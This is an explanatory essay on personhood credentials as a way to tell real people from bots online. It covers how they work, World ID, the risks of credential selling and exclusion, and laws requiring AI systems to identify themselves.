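A personhood credential is a digital token that shows that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for these tokens, drawing on decades of work on anonymous credentials. The proposal relies on two things that AI systems could not do when it was written: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography.

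Their definition has two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace how the person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites work together. A typical design would work like this:

1. A person gives the issuer evidence such as a passport or tax number. The issuer checks that this person doesn't already have one of its credentials, then signs one, which the person keeps on a phone.
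2. When the person joins a website, the phone calculates a pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the website's name. The same website always gets the same pseudonym, but other websites get unrelated ones.
3. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the website that the pseudonym comes from a properly signed credential without revealing which credential it is.
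4. The website checks whether this pseudonym has already used up its allowance of accounts.

The issuer doesn't have to be a government or use biometrics. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can take part online. But having several issuers loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a website accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can get a credential from each and open five accounts, and the website can't tell that they belong to the same person. A credential therefore proves that its holder is distinct only among the people who use the same issuer.

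The argument for these credentials is that every alternative has a serious weakness. Adler and colleagues expected behavioural checks to fail as AI improved, and much of the later evidence on CAPTCHAs and surveys supports that prediction. Fees exclude poorer people, criminals can get phone numbers in bulk, and identity documents reveal far more than a forum needs. Credentials limit how many identities one person can claim, although they don't stop anyone from lying.

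It also makes bans last. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 fake accounts and a site detects and bans half of the remaining ones each month. Without credentials, the operator replaces the banned accounts and the total never falls. If each account needs a different person's credential and the operator can't get more, only about one account is left after ten months, even though the detector misses half of the bots every month. However, people banned by mistake can't start again with a new account either.

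Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could link a credential to their AI agent to show that a real person is responsible for it. They expect honest users to do this, which would make an agent with no person behind it stand out. As with signed agents, this works only if nearly all honest users take part.

### What each proof leaves open

| Scheme | What a successful check proves | What remains unknown |
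|---|---|---|
| Signed agent | The sender holds a key published at a certain web address | Who gave the agent its instructions |
| Passkey | The sender holds the key registered for the account, on a device that reports somebody unlocked it | Whether the same person has other accounts |
| Personhood credential | An issuer gave the credential to a person, who has not used up this site's limit | Whether that person still controls it |

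None of the three proves good intentions. Reyzelman (2026) points out in *Intent, Not Identity* that a site can identify a signed agent without knowing whether to let it in. In Castle's example, a request signed by OpenAI might come from a customer who wants help with a purchase or from someone using the agent to guess passwords.

Passkeys and personhood credentials also don't prove that a person is typing. Someone can unlock a passkey and then let an agent use the account. Adler and colleagues accept that the holder of a personhood credential could verify a dating profile and then hand it to an AI to run a scam. A dating site that wanted to forbid this would have to rely again on behavioural signals, such as an account that is active at all hours. A trafficked worker in a scam compound would pass every check, because a real person would be running the scam.

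Loosemore therefore recommends that organisations also put safeguards on important actions, whoever appears to be taking them, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action. A spending cap works even if the agent has no signature and looks exactly like the customer.

### World ID

World ID is the largest attempt to issue something like a personhood credential. A person looks into an Orb, a ball-shaped camera that photographs their irises. Software converts the pictures into a code and checks that the same person hasn't enrolled before. The person can then prove to other services that they are a unique human without giving their name.

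Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, is linked to the 2024 proposal through Sam Altman, who co-founded the company and runs OpenAI, where Adler and Hitzig worked when they wrote the paper. They say the paper doesn't endorse World ID, and their definition doesn't require biometrics.

World ID, then called Worldcoin, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Its nearest rivals were much smaller; Proof of Humanity, for example, had about 17,000 members in 2022. By October 2026, people in more than 150 countries could download the World ID app, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). But downloads are a poor measure of how many people are verified, because the app's "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb.

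Investors and some businesses are interested in World ID. The World Foundation raised $52.5 million in July (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026). Tinder agreed to try World ID in Japan in 2025, and Reddit has considered it for suspicious accounts. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes new tools banks can use to check customers and the agents that act for them.

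Regulators have been less welcoming, mainly because of how the project collected its data. Adler and colleagues note that several governments had restricted it by 2024, though some later lifted their restrictions. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority stopped the project from paying people for iris scans, saying payment could distort their consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Payment is a problem for security as well as privacy, because someone who enrols only for the money may be willing to sell the credential.

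### Selling, lending and coercion

Adler and colleagues expect people to sell the use of their personhood credentials if sites don't limit it, as hired CAPTCHA solvers already sell their answers. They describe "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI.

Limiting how many accounts each credential can verify on a site makes it far more expensive to create fake accounts with rented credentials. Suppose a marketer wants 10,000 accounts on a forum and can rent a credential for, say, $20. Without a limit, one credential could verify all 10,000 accounts. If the forum allows one account per credential, the marketer must rent credentials from 10,000 people, for $200,000. Those people also can't open their own verified accounts on that forum, and they lose the chance permanently if the forum bans the accounts the marketer opened with their credentials.

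The limits do little to stop anyone who needs only a few accounts. A romance scammer can do a lot of harm with one verified profile, and $20 is a trivial cost for a scam that could bring in thousands.

They also don't stop people from selling the same credential once per site. Someone who charges $2 per site could earn $100 from 50 sites. No site would notice, because the system protects holders from tracking by giving each site an unrelated pseudonym and not letting the issuer see where they use the credential.

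To discourage people from selling their credentials, Adler and colleagues propose that credentials expire or that holders regularly verify themselves again, for example by showing the original passport. A buyer would then need the seller's continued help. But these requirements inconvenience everyone else, and they fail if the seller is willing to return or a criminal forces them to. Replacing lost credentials involves a similar trade-off. If replacement is easy, people can sell a credential, report it lost and get another. If it is hard, someone who loses a phone may also lose access to important services.

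### Exclusion, power and anonymity

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees often struggle to keep theirs. Websites that required credentials based on passports or tax numbers would exclude these people. An issuer that uses biometrics could include some of them, but they would still need a suitable phone and, for World ID, access to an Orb.

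Adler and colleagues reply that credentials should be optional for basic services and that there should be several ways to get one. They add that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity, and that a personhood credential might be easier for them to get. This is a reasonable hope, but an optional credential may not stay optional in practice. If a forum hides posts by unverified accounts, people without credentials can still post, but hardly anyone will read what they write.

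Issuers also gain power over who can speak online. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, or an issuer could secretly create extra credentials for its own fake accounts. Strong privacy makes these fake accounts harder to catch, because their credentials look the same as everyone else's. Audits, published software and a choice of issuers would help, although each additional issuer a site accepts lets everyone open another account.

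The cryptography protects anonymity only at the moment someone uses the credential. Websites can still recognise visitors by their browsers, email addresses or phone numbers. A dishonest site could also trick people into uploading a passport to "renew" a credential. Some people may speak less freely because they doubt a government-issued credential is untraceable, and few users can check the mathematics themselves.

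The strongest reply is that without credentials, platforms that can't tell people from bots may start to demand legal identities, which would be much worse for anonymity. That argument works only if credentials replace identity checks, because users gain no privacy when a site asks for both.

### Laws that require AI to identify itself

Some governments legally require AI systems to disclose that they are AI. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This clearly covers a customer-service chatbot, but it probably doesn't require a browsing agent to identify itself to a website when it fills in a form, because no person is on the other side of the exchange.

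A New York law would apply to such traffic more directly. Hulea (2026), in *Non-human traffic has overtaken human traffic*, reports that the state passed a Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act in June 2026 and that it requires bots to declare their identity and purpose, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

Adler and colleagues point out that earlier American proposals would have required people to disclose that they were using a bot, but not whom it was working for. A shop that knows only that its visitor is an agent still can't tell whether it is working for a customer or a thief.

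Disclosure laws have the same limit as voluntary signing. A romance scammer is already committing fraud and is unlikely to worry about a further penalty for not mentioning the AI. The laws could have more effect on legitimate companies that let their agents pass as ordinary browsers because they fear that sites will block them. If all their competitors had to identify their agents too, doing so would put these companies at less of a disadvantage.
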